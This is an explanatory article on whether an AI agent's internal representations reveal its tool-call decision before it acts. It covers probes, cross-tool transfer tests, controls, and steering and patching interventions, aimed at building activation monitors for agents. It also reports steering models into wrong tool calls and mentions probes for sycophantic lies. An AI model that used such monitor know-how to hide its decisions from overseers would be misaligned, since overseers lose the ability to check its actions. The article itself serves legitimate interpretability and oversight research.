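# Can an AI agent's decision be read before it reaches a particular tool?

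## Agents, tools and where a decision could sit in the network

An AI agent is a computer system in which a trained model picks actions and other software carries them out. Most current agents run on a large language model, a neural network that continues text, and act by calling tools such as a web search, a payment service, a calendar or a program that runs code. The model can also reply in words. Each tool is an output channel, and so is the reply in words. In other systems, an output channel may be a language or a robot limb.

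An agent with twenty tools has at least twenty-one output channels, and it is not obvious how its network comes to use one of them. The network may first form a decision about what to do and then carry it out through whichever channel is suitable, or each tool may have its own trigger. This matters for supervising agents by monitoring their networks, because a monitor that reads a decision common to all channels could cover a tool it was never trained on, such as one a customer has just added. If each tool has its own trigger, someone has to build and test the monitor again for every new tool.

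### One request, followed through

When a user asks "What is the weather in Tokyo?", the software around the model places the request in a longer text, the prompt, which also holds instructions and a list of the available tools. According to Hugging Face's *Tool use*, a guide to a widely used software library, the list gives each tool's name, the names and types of its arguments, and a description of what it does, but not its code. The network therefore receives each tool as a few lines of text.

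The software cuts the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network turns each token into a list of numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe what happens next in a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models. The numbers pass through a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token's position to another's, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. Both parts add their results to what is already there. So the hidden state at a given position, after $\ell$ layers, is a running sum:

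$$h_\ell = x + (a_1 + m_1) + \dots + (a_\ell + m_\ell)$$

where $x$ is the token's starting list and $a$ and $m$ are the contributions of the attention and feed-forward parts. Elhage and colleagues call this sum the residual stream. Whatever one layer writes into it stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it, which is why an observer has some hope of finding a decision there.

The last token of the prompt is the position to watch. Attention in these models only reaches backwards, so only this position has access to the whole prompt, and the model's first output comes from it. After the final layer, the model takes the dot product of the hidden state $h$ at this position with a row of output weights $u_v$ for each token $v$ in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, $s_v = u_v \cdot h$ (leaving out a rescaling step). The scores become probabilities, the software picks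 a token and appends it to the text, and the computation runs again for the next token.

OpenAI uses a request for the weather in Tokyo as an example in its guide to harmony, the text format on which it trained its gpt-oss models. The model first writes its chain of thought, the working text that comes before it acts. In this example, it notes that it needs the `get_current_weather` tool. It then writes a header that names this tool as the recipient, the arguments (location: Tokyo), and a special token that marks a call. A plain reply ends with a different special token. The model then stops. Outside software, not the model, runs the weather service and adds the result (20 degrees and sunny) to the conversation, and the model continues from the longer text.

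Models differ in the order in which they write the parts of a tool call. Google's *Function calling with Gemma 4* shows a marker that opens the call, then the tool's name, then the arguments. In Hugging Face's example, a model called Hermes 2 Pro writes the arguments before the name. The user had asked for the temperature in Paris, and the prompt offered one tool for temperature and another for wind speed. Only the temperature tool takes a unit, and the model wrote "celsius" before naming either tool, so some preference between them was presumably already present.

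When a model writes the tool's name before the arguments, the arguments can follow from the name, so arguments that fit the tool are poor evidence of an earlier plan. In *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed a model's hidden state to switch it from its weather tool to its search tool, and the argument changed from "Tokyo" to "weather in Tokyo". The arguments adapted in a similar way when they supplied a new name directly, without changing the hidden state.

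### Three ways to build the outputs

In the design just described, one set of weights writes the chain of thought, the reply and every tool call. The usual language-model agent has no tool-specific modules. Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, noting that tools enter through the context and not through the weights. A diagram of such a network therefore doesn't show where the decision ends and the tool begins. Experiments are needed to show whether a decision sits upstream of the tools, meaning earlier in the computation than any step that belongs to one of them.

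Other networks do have a visible seam. Tavakoli, Pardo and Kormushev (2018), in *Action Branching Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to control simulated bodies with many joints. A body with six joints and ten settings for each has a million possible combined actions, but only sixty outputs if each joint's setting gets its own score. Their network computes one representation of the situation and feeds it into several branches, one per joint, each with its own weights. Such a branch is an action module. For joint $d$ in situation $s$, the branch scores each setting $a_d$ as

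$$Q_d(s,a_d) = V(s) + \Big(A_d(s,a_d) - \text{average of } A_d \text{ over all settings}\Big)$$

and the highest score wins. $V(s)$ is a common estimate of how good the situation is, and $A_d$ is the advantage of one setting over the others.

Tavakoli and colleagues call the common trunk a "shared decision module", which overstates what it is known to do. $V(s)$ is the same for every setting, so it cannot affect which one is chosen; that choice happens in the branches. The architecture would allow the trunk to hold either a plan for the whole body or only a good description of the body's posture. Their experiments do show that sharing helps. A variant with a wholly separate network for each joint got rapidly worse as the number of joints grew, which they interpret as a failure to coordinate.

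In a third design, used in some robot controllers, a language backbone passes its hidden states to a motor module, which has separate weights and turns the states into movement. Here too, an observer can learn from the boundary between the modules only where a decision could cross.

### Five things that go by the name of "the decision"

Much confusion about agents comes from using the word "decision" for several things. In the Tokyo request, it could refer to at least five, and researchers have separated most of them.

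The first thing a readout could pick up is the topic of the request. After a model reads a question about the weather, its hidden state will carry information about weather whether or not the model is about to call a tool. Wu and colleagues could predict from the hidden state which tool a request needed, but a small text encoder that saw only the request, with no tool list and no agent, did about as well. In the base version of Gemma 3 4B, which has no instruction tuning, their readout found the right tool for 75% of requests, while the model itself wrote the right tool for 3%. Giving the model the opening of the answer did not fix this. Since the model hardly ever makes the call, a signal that accurate is surely about the topic.

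In the everyday sense, a decision can also be a judgement that a tool is needed, as when OpenAI's *Function calling* has a model "decide" that it needs data from a tool. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this need by having six models answer without tools and labelling the tasks they failed as the ones that needed a tool. A probe, a simple classifier trained on hidden states, then predicted the label before the model had written anything, with an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.96. (AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) Yet the models called tools indiscriminately. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks, most of which it could have done without tools.

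The decision to call a tool therefore needs separate treatment from the judgment that one is necessary. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) compares a probe for "a tool is necessary" with a probe for "a call follows". The two probes pick out partly similar directions at some intermediate points, but the directions are nearly at right angles in the late layers at the last token, which drive the next word. Two arbitrary directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles anyway, but if the call were a direct readout of the need, these two ought to line up there. Even a readable intention to call may not result in a registered call. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ASA*, point out that the software registers a call only if the model produces an exact string and valid arguments.

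Wu and colleagues isolate the choice of tool from the decision to call one. Their main prompts already contain the opening of a call, and the last prompt token is the quotation mark before the tool's name. The prompt therefore settles whether to call before the model does anything, so their results bear only on which tool it picks.

Last, the model has to prepare the tool's name. Just before it writes `get_weather`, its hidden state must favour the token "get", which can look a lot like a choice of tool. Four tools on Wu and colleagues' list begin with "get". When they pushed the final hidden state of a weather request towards `get_news`, the push favoured a first token that the model was going to write anyway and did not change the choice of tool. Any answer that began with "get" still ended as `get_weather`.

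Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, had language models reason in writing through puzzles with several candidate answers and examined the hidden state just before a model first mentioned a wrong candidate. In Qwen3.5-4B, their reader identified the candidate about to be named 96.6% of the time, against 23.4% by chance. It identified the eventual answer only 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected by chance. A researcher who tested only the moment before the final answer would have seen high accuracy and might well have taken it as evidence of a decision.

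The pattern reversed when Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on general-knowledge questions with extended reasoning switched on. The signal for the final answer was stronger than the signal for the next mention. The model, task, positions and reader all differed between the two experiments, so it is unclear which of these caused the reversal.

### What a shared decision variable would have to satisfy

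A decision variable is an internal quantity whose value determines what the agent will do, and changing that value changes the action. It must meet four conditions to count as shared between output channels.

The decision must be readable, meaning that for some direction $w$ in the space of hidden states, the projection $w \cdot h$ predicts the action. Readability alone is weak evidence of a decision, because the topic of a request is readable too.

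The decision must be encoded the same way for every tool, so that one rule, $w \cdot h > b$, works for both the email tool and the payment tool. A probe trained on all the tools at once might succeed by learning a separate pattern for each, so it is more informative to test the probe on a tool left out of its training data.

It must be causal in each channel. Adding a multiple of $w$ to the hidden state (steering), or copying in the value from another run (activation patching), should change what the agent does, whichever tool it is using.

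The decision must also be present before the channel-specific steps. This requirement is the awkward one for a model that writes its calls as text, because "before" can refer to earlier tokens or to earlier layers. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) describes a probe that reads the last token of a finished call. That may work well for catching an error before the software executes the call, but the model has already written the tool's name and arguments, so the probe could be reading that text. The same problem arises across layers at a single token. Wu and colleagues compared their steering direction with an output direction built only from the output weights of the tools' names. At the last layer, the output direction switched at least as many calls as theirs. In the middle layers, their direction switched more, so some part of the choice of tool exists before the layers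 that mainly prepare the name.

*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) comes closest to claiming that all this has been found. It reports a tool-call vector that transfers across tools, domains and forms of request. The claim is about the decision whether to call a tool, so the choice of which tool to call could still work differently for every tool.

That possibility is one of two alternatives to a shared variable. A single set of weights can hold a separate decision for each channel, each along its own direction. Chen and colleagues found that their steering directions for tool use had irregular geometry. They argue that this is to be expected, because a tool is introduced as text in the prompt and training never gave it a fixed place in the network.

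On the other rival account, the decision forms only as the output is written, so it can't be read earlier. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that can act or abstain, offers some support. Three quarters of the way through the chain of thought, a probe for the decision did no better than a classifier that saw only the text, with AUROC between 0.64 and 0.68. At the end of the reasoning, the probe reached 0.976. That figure may be high because the finished reasoning states the decision explicitly, and *Why2Speak* warns that a late probe may be picking up the explanation.

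Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found nearly the opposite for tool calls. In two models and on two benchmarks, a probe predicted the call decision with an AUROC above 0.9 before the first token of reasoning. Steering along the probe's direction flipped the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark. The tasks may explain part of the disagreement, because some prompts in one of the benchmarks come with an empty tool list, which nearly determines the outcome. The two findings may also be partly compatible. The probe's accuracy dropped soon after reasoning began and returned to nearly perfect by the end of the reasoning, and the earliest reading agreed with the last one a little over 80% of the time. An early leaning that the reasoning sometimes overturns would fit those numbers better than a decision made once and then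 carried out.

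## How to test whether one decision signal serves several tools

Suppose an agent has an email tool and a payment tool, and on any request it can either make the call or hold back. The call decision $d$ is $+1$ for a call and $-1$ for no call. The test checks whether the network encodes $d$ in the same way for both tools, and whether the calls depend on that encoding. Its six steps are matching the requests, fitting a direction for each tool, trying it on a tool left out of the fitting, comparing the directions, changing the hidden state, and repeating all of this at every layer.

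### Requests in which only the decision changes

The agent has to call the tool on some requests and not on others, while the topic and the tool list stay the same. The decision should depend on a combination of details, so that no single word predicts it. For example, the prompt could say to pay only invoices under 100 dollars, or only invoices over 100 dollars, and the invoice could be for 80 or 120 dollars. Each rule and each amount then appears equally often with paying and with not paying. "Pay the March invoice" and "Summarise the March invoice" would be a poor pair, because the word "pay" is enough to predict the decision. The email tool needs an equivalent set, perhaps with a limit on the number of recipients.

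Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, matched their requests by giving models a single tool, which fetches a web page, and keeping the page's address fixed while they varied what the user wanted done with it. They also divided harmful requests into a topic $A$, a requested operation $B$ and a modifier $C$ such as "step by step", and neutralised or removed each part separately, which made eight versions of each request. The effect of the operation is the average change in the calling rate $\rho$ when the original operation is present:

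$$\beta_B=\frac14\sum_{A,C\in\{0,1\}}\big[\rho(A,1,C)-\rho(A,0,C)\big]$$

Here 1 stands for the original wording and 0 for neutral or missing wording. Nawal and colleagues caution that replacing the operation changes a request's meaning, vocabulary and sometimes its naturalness at once, so $\beta_B$ doesn't isolate the effect of harmfulness.

The prompts being compared can't be perfectly matched if the probe reads the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. That state is a fixed function of the prompt, so identical prompts would produce identical states, and the probe couldn't tell them apart. The text must therefore differ somewhere. An experimenter can at best make sure that the difference isn't the topic and isn't the same few words for every tool.

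The labels should record what the agent did. If a model ignores the 100-dollar rule and pays everything, labels taken from the rule describe a decision the model never made. Nawal and colleagues separated the presence of a harmful operation from the model's decision by computing two directions. They computed one from requests with and without the operation, and the other from requests that all contained it, some of which led to a call and some of which did not.

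### Fitting a direction for each tool

A logistic probe turns the hidden state $h$ into a probability:

$$P(d=+1\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Training adjusts the direction $w$ and the offset $b$ until these probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. A simpler method takes the difference of means, which requires no training at all:

$$w=\bar h_{d=+1}-\bar h_{d=-1}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average hidden state for each decision.

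A logistic probe and the difference of means can point in quite different directions. Suppose the network stores the decision three times, as $(d,d,d)$, and the first copy has a tenth of the noise of the other two. The best linear probe weights each copy by the inverse of its squared noise, so the first copy gets a hundred times the weight of either of the others. The difference of means weights all three equally. The logistic probe predicts the decision more accurately here. But if the agent's action follows the majority of the three copies, moving the hidden state along the logistic direction changes almost only the first copy, and the other two still determine the action. An experimenter might then wrongly conclude that the signal has no effect. I would be wary of any steering result that rests on a logistic direction alone; the difference of means is a sensible second direction to try.

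### Testing the probe on a tool left out

The usual test on a random share of the examples puts every tool in both the training data and the test data. To look for a shared signal, the experimenter leaves out each of the $K$ tools in turn and averages the results:

$$\text{cross-channel transfer}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\text{accuracy on tool }k\text{ after training on the others}\big)$$

Neuroscientists use the same idea, which Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) call cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*. They recorded neurons in two monkeys that had learned to hold or release a button in response to four images. The correct responses switched without warning between two sets of rules, called contexts, so the four images and two contexts made eight conditions. To measure CCGP for context, they trained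 a linear classifier on three conditions from each context, tested it on the remaining two, and averaged the accuracy over all such choices of conditions.

In two of their recordings, an ordinary classifier trained on all conditions identified the context equally well, about 90% of the time, but CCGP differed. It was about 80% in the anterior cingulate cortex, recorded mostly before the animal could react to the image, and at chance in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, recorded after the image appeared.

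Ordinary decoding is permissive because a few conditions in a large space can be divided in many ways. Eight conditions split into two groups of four in 35 ways, and Bernardi and colleagues could decode nearly all of them, including groupings with no meaning in the task. They checked cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) on an artificial network they had trained to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even and whether it was large or small, so they knew the right answer. All 35 groupings could be decoded from the network's last hidden layer, but only the two it had learned to report had a CCGP above chance.

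A probe trained on many tools at once can succeed even if the tools share no decision signal. For example, twenty tools with two decisions each give forty clusters of hidden states. In a space of $n$ dimensions, a flat boundary can separate up to $n+1$ points however they are divided into two groups, barring unlucky alignments. With a few thousand dimensions and tight clusters, a linear probe will therefore separate the two decisions across all twenty tools.

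Transfer can also fail because moving from one tool to another shifts all hidden states by a constant. The direction still ranks calls above non-calls, but the offset $b$ is wrong. Accuracy can then fall to 50% while AUROC, which ignores the offset, stays at 1. Experimenters should report both, because a new threshold for the new tool is enough to fix this fault.

The number of tools limits the precision of the result more than the number of requests does. In the steering tests by Wu and colleagues, the uncertainty on a success rate was about ±7 percentage points when they treated every pair of tools as independent, but about ±20 when they accounted for the same target tools appearing in multiple pairs. A transfer score from three tools is therefore very weak evidence, even if it is based on thousands of requests.

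### A toy network with two tools

Suppose a network's hidden state has only two or three numbers, and let $t=+1$ for the email tool and $t=-1$ for the payment tool. Both decisions occur equally often with both tools, and there is no noise.

In the first version, the hidden state is $(d,t)$. With the email tool, the average state is $(1,1)$ for a call and $(-1,1)$ for no call, so the difference of means is $w=(2,0)$ and the threshold is zero. The corresponding payment states, $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, score $2$ and $-2$. The email probe classifies both correctly because the network encodes the decision the same way for both tools.

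Now let the hidden state be $(dt,t)$. The email states are the same as before, and so is the probe. A payment call has the state $(-1,-1)$ and scores $-2$, while holding back has the state $(1,-1)$ and scores $2$, so the email probe is wrong on every payment case. This is very different from chance, because the payment states do carry the decision along the email direction, with the sign reversed. A linear probe trained on both tools gets at most three of the four cases right. A more flexible probe could get all four right by multiplying the two numbers, since $dt\cdot t=d$.

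Finally, let the state be $(d,0,1)$ for email and $(0,d,-1)$ for payment, so that each tool has its own axis. A probe trained on both tools finds $w=(1,1,0)$, which gives every state a score of $d$, so the probe is always right. A probe trained on email alone finds $w=(2,0,0)$, which gives every payment state a score of zero, so the probe does no better than chance on payment.

| Hidden state | Linear probe trained on both tools | Trained on email, tested on payment | Cosine between the tools' directions |
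|---|---|---|---|
| $(d,t)$ | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| $(dt,t)$ | 75% at most | 0% | −1 |
| $(d,0,1)$ or $(0,d,-1)$ | 100% | 50% | 0 |

Pooled accuracy is perfect both when the tools have a common code and when each has its own, so it does not show that they share a variable.

Something like the separate-axes case occurs in real models. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect false statements. Probes trained on ordinary kinds of truth barely beat chance (AUROC around 0.55) on sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user, but a probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists and that the narrower probes failed to find it. However, the toy network shows that a probe trained on examples of every kind can succeed without any common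 code. A harder test would have been to leave one kind of lie out of the joint training and then test the probe on it.

### Controls for the probe

The simplest control is to shuffle the labels and fit the probe again. If it still scores well on held-out examples, something is wrong with the procedure. But passing this control means little. Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, trained a probe to predict whether the output of one tool call supplied an argument for a later one. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.869, against an average of 0.491 with shuffled labels. However, a classifier given only five numbers about the order of the calls reached 0.792, and one that used tool names, order and overlapping text reached 0.830. The hidden state added some information, but much less than the comparison with shuffled labels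 suggests.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a more demanding control for probes that might be learning the task by themselves. Their probes predicted the part of speech of each word in a sentence. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary one random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising words. They call the gap between real and control accuracy selectivity:

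$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, giving it a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The neural network was 0.1 points more accurate on the real task, but its high control score leaves much less reason to believe that it was detecting grammar.

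In a control task, the random labels must follow a rule that a probe could memorise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* omits this requirement when it describes a control task as random labels assigned to inputs.

If each input has its own random label, as in this 2026 survey of interpretability research, no probe can predict the labels of new inputs. Control accuracy therefore stays at chance, and almost any probe looks selective.

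For agents, the identity of the tool is worth controlling for. If an agent calls its calendar on 90% of requests and its payment tool on 10%, a probe that recognises only the tool will predict the call decision correctly 90% of the time. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem, in which a hidden state's position in a chain of thought helps to predict the label. One of its controls gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. With tools in place of positions, the first control measures how easily a probe can recognise the tool, and the second tests whether it separates calls from non-calls within one tool.

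*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks as trivial and unnatural because they give each word a fixed random label, whereas a word like "love" can be a noun in one sentence and a verb in another. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the premise that success on random labels comes from the probe alone. Hewitt and Liang's own results partly support this doubt. The same linear probe had a selectivity of 26.0 on one layer of a language model and 31.4 on the next, and they suggest that word identity was easier to read from the earlier layer. Selectivity is more useful for choosing between probes on the same hidden states than for comparing layers.

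A text-only classifier helps check whether the probe has picked up the wording of the requests. It trains on the same labels and splits as the probe but receives only the requests, not the agent's hidden states. The test set should also include requests with new wording, because high accuracy on familiar wording may not carry over. In *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a study of moral reasoning in language models, classifiers based on word counts scored 100% on the original questions but fell to chance on rewritten ones. The study's probe kept an accuracy of 59%, so it had picked up something beyond word counts, but a hand-written list of keywords reached 75%.

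If a text-only classifier predicts the agent's choice as well as the probe does, the probe's accuracy is not evidence of a decision. The agent may still have made one, because its choice depends on the text, and a good enough classifier could predict that choice from the text alone.

For the last control, the experimenter has to hold out tools and requests together, because splitting by tool is no use if the same request template appears on both sides of the split. Tools with similar functions, such as email and messaging, belong on the same side. The experimenter also has to choose the layer and steering strength before anyone looks at the held-out data. Nawal and colleagues chose their layer and direction on one set of behaviours and tested them on another, and the effects were far smaller than when they chose and tested on the same pool.

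### Comparing the tools' directions

With a direction for each tool, the next comparison is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(w_1,w_2)=\frac{w_1\cdot w_2}{\lVert w_1\rVert\,\lVert w_2\rVert}$$

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are parallel, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Bernardi and colleagues average these cosines over pairs of conditions and call the result the parallelism score. A high score usually goes with good transfer, but they point out exceptions. The two decisions may lie much closer together for one tool than for another, or noise may tilt the fitted boundary.

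A low cosine between two tools' directions is harder to interpret because noise alone can produce it. For example, if two estimates of the same direction each contain independent noise three times as long as the true direction, their expected cosine is about $1/(1+3^2)=0.1$. A useful reference is the cosine between two directions fitted to separate halves of one tool's data, since directions from different tools are unlikely to match more closely than directions from the same tool.

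Ordinary cosine also gives every dimension the same weight, including those in which hidden states barely vary. Ying and colleagues correct for this with the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the test data:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_1,w_2)=\frac{w_1^\top\Sigma\,w_2}{\sqrt{w_1^\top\Sigma\,w_1}\,\sqrt{w_2^\top\Sigma\,w_2}}$$

The hidden states had 8,192 dimensions but varied mainly along fewer than 100. The corrected cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

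Even a precisely measured cosine of zero does not show that the tools use separate mechanisms. In the toy network with separate axes, the sum of the first two numbers is $d$ for both tools, and their difference is $d$ for email and $-d$ for payment. The same hidden states therefore fit two descriptions, one with a separate signal for each tool and one with a shared signal plus a tool-specific one. Because the states are identical, the two descriptions cannot be distinguished with a probe or cosine. An intervention is needed to test whether later layers use the sum or use each number only for its own tool.

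Two directions at right angles to each other are not necessarily independent. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found that removing one direction associated with refusal changed how strongly later layers expressed another direction at right angles to it, because the layers in between had mixed the two.

### Changing the hidden state in each channel

A probe can succeed by reading information that the network never uses. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced which internal components contributed to a probe's score and which contributed to the model's output. Removing the components that contributed only to the probe made its score collapse, but changed no outputs in three of four settings and a quarter of outputs in the fourth. When the components that contributed only to the output were removed, every output changed and the probe's score hardly did.

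Three interventions test for use: steering, ablation (which removes the direction from the hidden state) and activation patching. With $\hat w$ for the direction scaled to length one, they are:

$$\text{steering: } h\leftarrow h+\alpha\hat w$$

$$\text{ablation: } h\leftarrow h-(\hat w\cdot h)\,\hat w$$

$$\text{patching: } h\leftarrow h+(\hat w\cdot h'-\hat w\cdot h)\,\hat w$$

where $h'$ is the hidden state from the other run. Steering shows that a direction can change the action. Ablation comes closer to showing that the agent normally relies on it.

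To test for sharing, the experimenter fits the direction on one tool and intervenes while the agent is working with another. In the toy network with state $(d,t)$, take an email request on which the agent holds back, $(-1,1)$, and copy in the decision from a payment request that leads to a call, $(1,-1)$. The result is $(1,1)$, the state of an email request that leads to a call. If email and payment decisions instead have separate axes, the first two coordinates, the same patch along the pooled direction $(1,1,0)$ turns $(-1,0,1)$ into $(0,1,1)$. If later layers use the sum of the two decision values, the agent now makes the call. If they use only the email axis, its value is zero, halfway between holding back and calling. The experimenter can distinguish these cases by adding a push along the payment axis alone, which can affect an email request only if later layers use that axis for email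 too.

Steering along a pooled direction is less informative because it can change the agent's decision even if the two axes are unrelated. For example, adding $2(1,1,0)$ to $(-1,0,1)$ gives $(1,2,1)$, and the agent sends the email.

Each intervention needs a control, because any large enough disturbance may change what an agent does. For steering, Wu and colleagues used random vectors of the same length as their steering vectors. Random directions are a weaker control for ablation. In a space of 4,000 dimensions, a random direction holds on average one four-thousandth of the hidden state's squared length, so removing it changes the state much less than removing a direction along which the states vary a lot. A fairer control would remove an equal amount, for instance along a direction fitted to an unrelated property of the requests.

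A successful intervention does not show that its direction is the only one that would work. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) added random vectors at right angles to steering vectors for formality, politeness and sentiment, and the effect on the model's text barely changed. So the steering directions for two tools may look quite different and still work through the same component.

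Interventions can also put the network into states it never reaches by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple geometric example. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius $r$. One state is at the right-hand edge, $(r,0)$, and another is at the top, $(0,r)$. Combining the first coordinate of the first state with the second coordinate of the second gives $(r,r)$, which is $r\sqrt2$ from the centre and so outside the disc. Grant and colleagues found that several common methods, including patching along a difference of means, also produced states outside the natural range.

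An unnatural state often does no harm, because later layers ignore the part that is out of place. But Grant and colleagues also built networks in which such a state activated a normally inactive pathway that happened to produce the expected behaviour. An experimenter would have taken that behaviour as confirmation. The toy state $(0,1,1)$ is unnatural because neither tool ever produces it.

A basic precaution is to keep $w\cdot h$ within its range in ordinary runs. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) goes further and steers along a curve fitted to the model's natural states, rather than along a straight line that may leave them. Ablation can also move the projection outside its normal range. If the projection normally lies between 5 and 7, setting it to zero is a large change, and replacing it with its average changes it less.

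A failed patch is weak evidence too. A single direction at a single token can miss a signal spread over several dimensions or several tokens, as with the three copies of the decision that outvoted a change to one. Distributed alignment search, which Grant and colleagues describe, looks for a larger set of dimensions. It learns a change of coordinates $W$, swaps a chosen block of the new coordinates between two runs, and changes back:

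$$\hat h=W^{-1}\big((I-D)\,W h+D\,W h'\big)$$

$D$ is a matrix of zeros and ones that selects the block. Training adjusts $W$ until the swap produces the behaviour that the other run's decision should cause. Because this search is more flexible and selects for the right behaviour, it may find dimensions that are inactive in normal use. Testing the learned block on a tool left out of the search is therefore even more important than with a simple direction.

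### Repeating the test at every layer

The final step is to fit new directions at each layer and repeat the transfer and intervention tests. The earliest layer where both tests succeed may be where a shared decision becomes available. If only the transfer test succeeds, the layer may hold just the information needed to make the decision, such as the invoice amount and the payment rule.

In late layers, preparation for the next token can look like a decision to call a tool, just as favouring the token "get" can look like a choice of tool. In many formats, every tool call begins with the same marker. A direction that only favours this marker over the first word of a reply would be readable, transfer perfectly to new tools and steer all of them, and the directions found for different tools would have a cosine near 1.

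The comparison with an output direction is meant to catch this. For the call decision, the output direction uses the marker and the first word of a reply in place of the tools' names:

$$u=u_{\text{call marker}}-u_{\text{first word of a reply}}$$

At each layer, the experimenter compares steering with the fitted direction to steering with $u$, using vectors of equal length and the same held-out requests. If $u$ works as well, the test gives no evidence that the fitted direction captures anything beyond a preference for the marker. The experimenter can also subtract the component of $w$ along $u$ and check whether the remainder still changes the action.

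If the fitted direction performs better in the middle layers, the result is encouraging but not conclusive, because the output weights apply to the final hidden state. Earlier layers may prepare the same marker along a different direction, which later layers then convert. If a direction fitted on calls that open with one marker also controls calls that open with another, or still works after the experimenter renames the tools, it is much less likely that the direction is just preparing a particular token.

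## Choosing among tools: what the hidden state shows before the call

Tool choice suits these tests because an experimenter can fix in advance that the model will make a call, leaving open only which tool it calls. Wu and colleagues do this by writing the opening of the call into the prompt. Their main tool list has fifteen tools, including `get_weather`, `send_email`, `book_flight` and `translate`. Their main steering results come from eight instruction-tuned models in the Gemma 3, Qwen and Llama 3.1 families, with 4 to 27 billion parameters.

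### One vector for each tool

The tool vector $\bar h_k$ for tool $k$ is the model's average hidden state at the last token of the prompt, taken over two or three requests that clearly call for that tool.

To read a new request, they compare its hidden state with every tool vector and pick the tool with the highest cosine similarity. They tested this on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark with about four candidate tools per request. At the last layer, this method picked the right tool for 74% of requests in Gemma 3 4B, 66% in Gemma 3 12B and 53% in Llama 3.1 8B. The models named the right tool in their output for 90% to 95% of requests, so the method evidently misses part of the information the models use to choose.

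The same vectors switch the model from tool $a$ to tool $b$:

$$h\leftarrow h+\alpha\,(\bar h_b-\bar h_a)$$

With $\alpha=0.7$, the edit covers 70% of the distance between the two vectors. In the standard version, the researchers add it once, at the last layer and the last prompt token, and the model then writes the rest of the call without further edits. When they steered Gemma 3 4B from the alarm tool to the stock tool, it responded to "Set alarm for 7am" by requesting the share price of Apple (AAPL), although the user had mentioned no company.

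Fifteen tools give $15\times14=210$ ordered pairs. Each tool's vector came from two requests, and a third, held-out request served as the test. With the edit, Gemma 3 4B produced the full name of the target tool in 56% of pairs, and Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3 14B each did so in 78%. Without the edit, none of the eight models named the target in more than 3 of the 210 pairs.

### Why the earlier abstract gave higher figures

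The 2026 web page of the machine-learning conference ICML still shows an earlier abstract, in which Wu and colleagues report 93% to 100% for models of this size. Most of the difference comes from the scoring. The earlier version counted a switch as soon as the model's next token matched the start of the target's name, so a push towards `get_news` that ended in `get_weather` counted as a success. On the 210 held-out pairs, scores range from 81% to 100% under that rule and from 56% to 78% under the full-name rule. Keeping the test request out of the vectors also matters. Under the earlier rule, Gemma 3 4B scored 100% in a looser run on the same tool list and 83% with held-out requests.

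The stricter figures have their own ceiling of 79%, because the edit acts on the first token of the tool's name and four of the fifteen names begin with "get". Each of the other eleven tools can be the target from fourteen sources, which makes 154 possible switches. From each of the eleven sources outside the "get" group, the edit can produce "get", but the model then completes the name the same way whichever of the four tools was the target. That adds at most eleven switches, for a total of 165 out of 210. The two best models made 163 switches.

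The 78% figure therefore reflects the names on the list as much as the network. Wu and colleagues also ran three of the models on a renamed list in which no two names begin the same way. On that list, the last-layer edit switched 187 of 210 pairs in Gemma 3 4B, 188 in Qwen 3 4B and 165 in Llama 3.1 8B.

### Pushing towards a tool or towards its name

A successful switch at the last layer provides little evidence about how the model chose. The model computes the token scores directly from that hidden state, so any successful edit there must raise the score of the target's first token relative to the others. The comparison with an output direction is informative only at earlier layers, because the layers that follow still process the edited state.

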